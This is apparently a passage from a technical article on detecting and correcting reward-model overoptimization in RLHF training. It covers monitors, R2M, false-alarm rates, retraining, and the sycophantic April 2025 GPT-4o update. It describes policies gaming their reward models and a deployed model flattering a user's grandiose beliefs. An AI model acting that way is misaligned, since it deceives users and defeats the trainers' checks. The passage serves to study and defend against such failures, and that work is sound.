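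The detector can monitor a policy trained against a different reward model, as long as the developer also trains an InfoRM model. InfoRM's compression seems to be essential, because outliers in a standard reward model's representations didn't reliably correspond to hacked responses.

An important gap in the validation is that no human labels or gold scores confirmed which responses were hacked. GPT-4 checked for kinds of hacking that researchers already knew about. Both GPT-4 and the detector could miss an exploit that GPT-4 also rates as good, or one that looks ordinary in the compressed representation. The detector also measures how unusual a response is, not how bad it is. Normal responses in these experiments stayed close to the starting distribution, but those from a policy that learned a new skill might not.

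The detector's false alarm rate may also be higher than the nominal 1%. The researchers discard extreme vectors to make the starting distribution closer to normal, which shrinks the estimated spread and can make ordinary responses look more unusual than they are. A trainer can measure the real rate by running the detector on new responses from the starting policy. If it flags 4% of them, a MOP of 5% during training is only weak evidence of overoptimization.

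They also use the Mahalanobis distance as a penalty during training, and policies trained with it have a consistently low MOP. This is hardly independent evidence of success, because the penalty and MOP use the same distance. The penalty also improved results in the GPT-4 comparisons, which are more informative.

### Evidence from the policy's hidden states

The policy's internal activations, or *hidden states*, may carry similar information. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states that a policy produces for pairs of responses. Pairs with one "preferred" and one "rejected" response had less similar hidden states on average than pairs with the same label, and the difference grew in deeper layers. Responses with similar hidden states also tended to get similar scores from the reward model.

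These correlations across many pairs don't show that hidden states can reveal when a policy has started to exploit its reward model. The correlation with reward scores would exist even if the scores were wrong. A direct test would record hidden states throughout a run with a known decline in gold score, then check whether they changed before the decline and how often the same change occurred in healthy runs.

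Huang and colleagues instead use hidden states to adapt the reward model. Their method, R2M, feeds the policy's last-layer hidden states into the reward model and updates a small part of it after every training step. R2M raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 points over ordinary reinforcement learning on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions.

The updates need no new human labels because, for each prompt, R2M treats the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. If the reward model already gives its highest score to an exploit, the update will strengthen that mistake. The better win rates suggest that this wasn't the dominant effect in these experiments, but they don't rule it out in a longer run.

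### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the deployed model extremely sycophantic. Lambert describes a user who told the model they felt like both "god" and a "prophet". The model called this "incredibly powerful" and encouraged the belief. He says preference data can reinforce sycophancy by giving too much weight to support or confidence and too little to accuracy.

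If the preference data favours flattery, many of the usual checks will miss the problem. A monitor trained on the other half of the comparisons would also score flattery highly, and fresh labels from the same annotators could make the policy look better as it became more flattering. Length and formatting may not change. To catch the problem, the trainer needs prompts that invite flattery, such as false or grandiose claims from a user, and reviewers told to judge whether the reply is accurate and good for the user. The tests by Fein and colleagues, in which reward models often preferred a user's wrong suggestion, could also reveal the risk before policy training begins.

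### What a false alarm costs

A check that runs often will eventually give a false alarm. If a healthy run has a 1% chance of triggering an alarm at each of 100 independent evaluations, the chance of at least one is 63%. Requiring two alarms in a row helps, but less than it would if the evaluations were independent, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar.

When exploits are rare, most alarms about individual responses can be false, even if the detector catches nearly every exploit. Suppose 2% of responses exploit the reward model, and a detector flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 responses, it flags 18 exploits and 49 ordinary responses, so only 27% of the flagged responses are exploits. This is good enough for choosing which responses to read, but not for deciding to end a run.

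In the two invented runs, stopping run A at a divergence of 4 because of a false alarm would give up about half the quality it reaches by 25, while letting run B continue from 4 to 25 would lose about 85% of its gain. Because either mistake can lose this much quality, an alarm from an easily computed signal should lead to a pause and a set of human comparisons before the trainer does anything irreversible.

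### Stopping, going back or retraining

Stopping makes sense if the current policy is good enough or if nobody can collect more labels. The final checkpoint may not be the one to keep, because true quality has probably been falling for a while by the time a problem is visible. A monitor that shares some of the reward model's errors will also tend to peak after true quality does, so the trainer should have people compare several saved checkpoints, including some from before the monitor's peak.

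Continuing from an earlier checkpoint with the same reward model will probably lead back to the same exploit. A stronger KL penalty may only delay it, if Gao and colleagues' result holds. To make further progress, the trainer has to change the reward, for example by penalizing ensemble disagreement or by retraining the reward model on labels for the policy's recent responses.

Bai and colleagues retrained roughly once a week. They used their best policies to collect new comparisons, mixed these with the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy. Because reinforcement learning makes responses less varied, they collected responses from several checkpoints at once. In a controlled test, they trained one policy with about 44,000 comparisons from the initial models and another with the same number drawn equally from initial, selected and reinforcement-trained responses. Crowdworkers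 clearly preferred the second policy, so the benefit didn't come from having more data.

Gao and colleagues estimated how much retraining could help in theory. If a policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula predicts an extra gain of

β × d × log k.

For run B, with β = 0.3 and d = 5, four rounds would add about 2.1 and bring the final quality to 2.2, well above run A. This is surely too optimistic, because the formula assumes that each new reward model is as good on the new responses as the original was on the old ones, although better responses are harder to rank. It also assumes that the distances from each round add up. Retraining doesn't reduce the losses from random error, which are part of α, and it can't remove a bias that the annotators still have.

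Points on the reward curve from before and after the reward model is retrained also can't be compared directly. If the average reward was 3.0 before retraining and is 0.4 afterwards, the policy may not have changed, because the level of the scores is arbitrary and their scale may be different too. R2M has this problem at every step because its reward model keeps changing.

The trainer can make scores from different reward models comparable by keeping a fixed set of responses from the starting policy and every saved checkpoint, and scoring them all with each new reward model. For each reward model, subtracting the starting policy's average score on each prompt and dividing by a common measure of spread gives a curve that covers every saved checkpoint. If the old model's curve rises throughout but the new model's curve flattens after a divergence of 4, the later improvement probably came from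 exploiting an error in the old model that the new labels corrected. The trainer should keep some of the new labels out of training to confirm this.

The KL divergence also needs a fixed reference. If you measure it from the policy at the start of each round, it resets to zero every round and doesn't show how far the policy has moved overall. Human win rates against a fixed checkpoint don't depend on the reward model, so they stay comparable across rounds as long as the prompts and the annotators' instructions stay the same.
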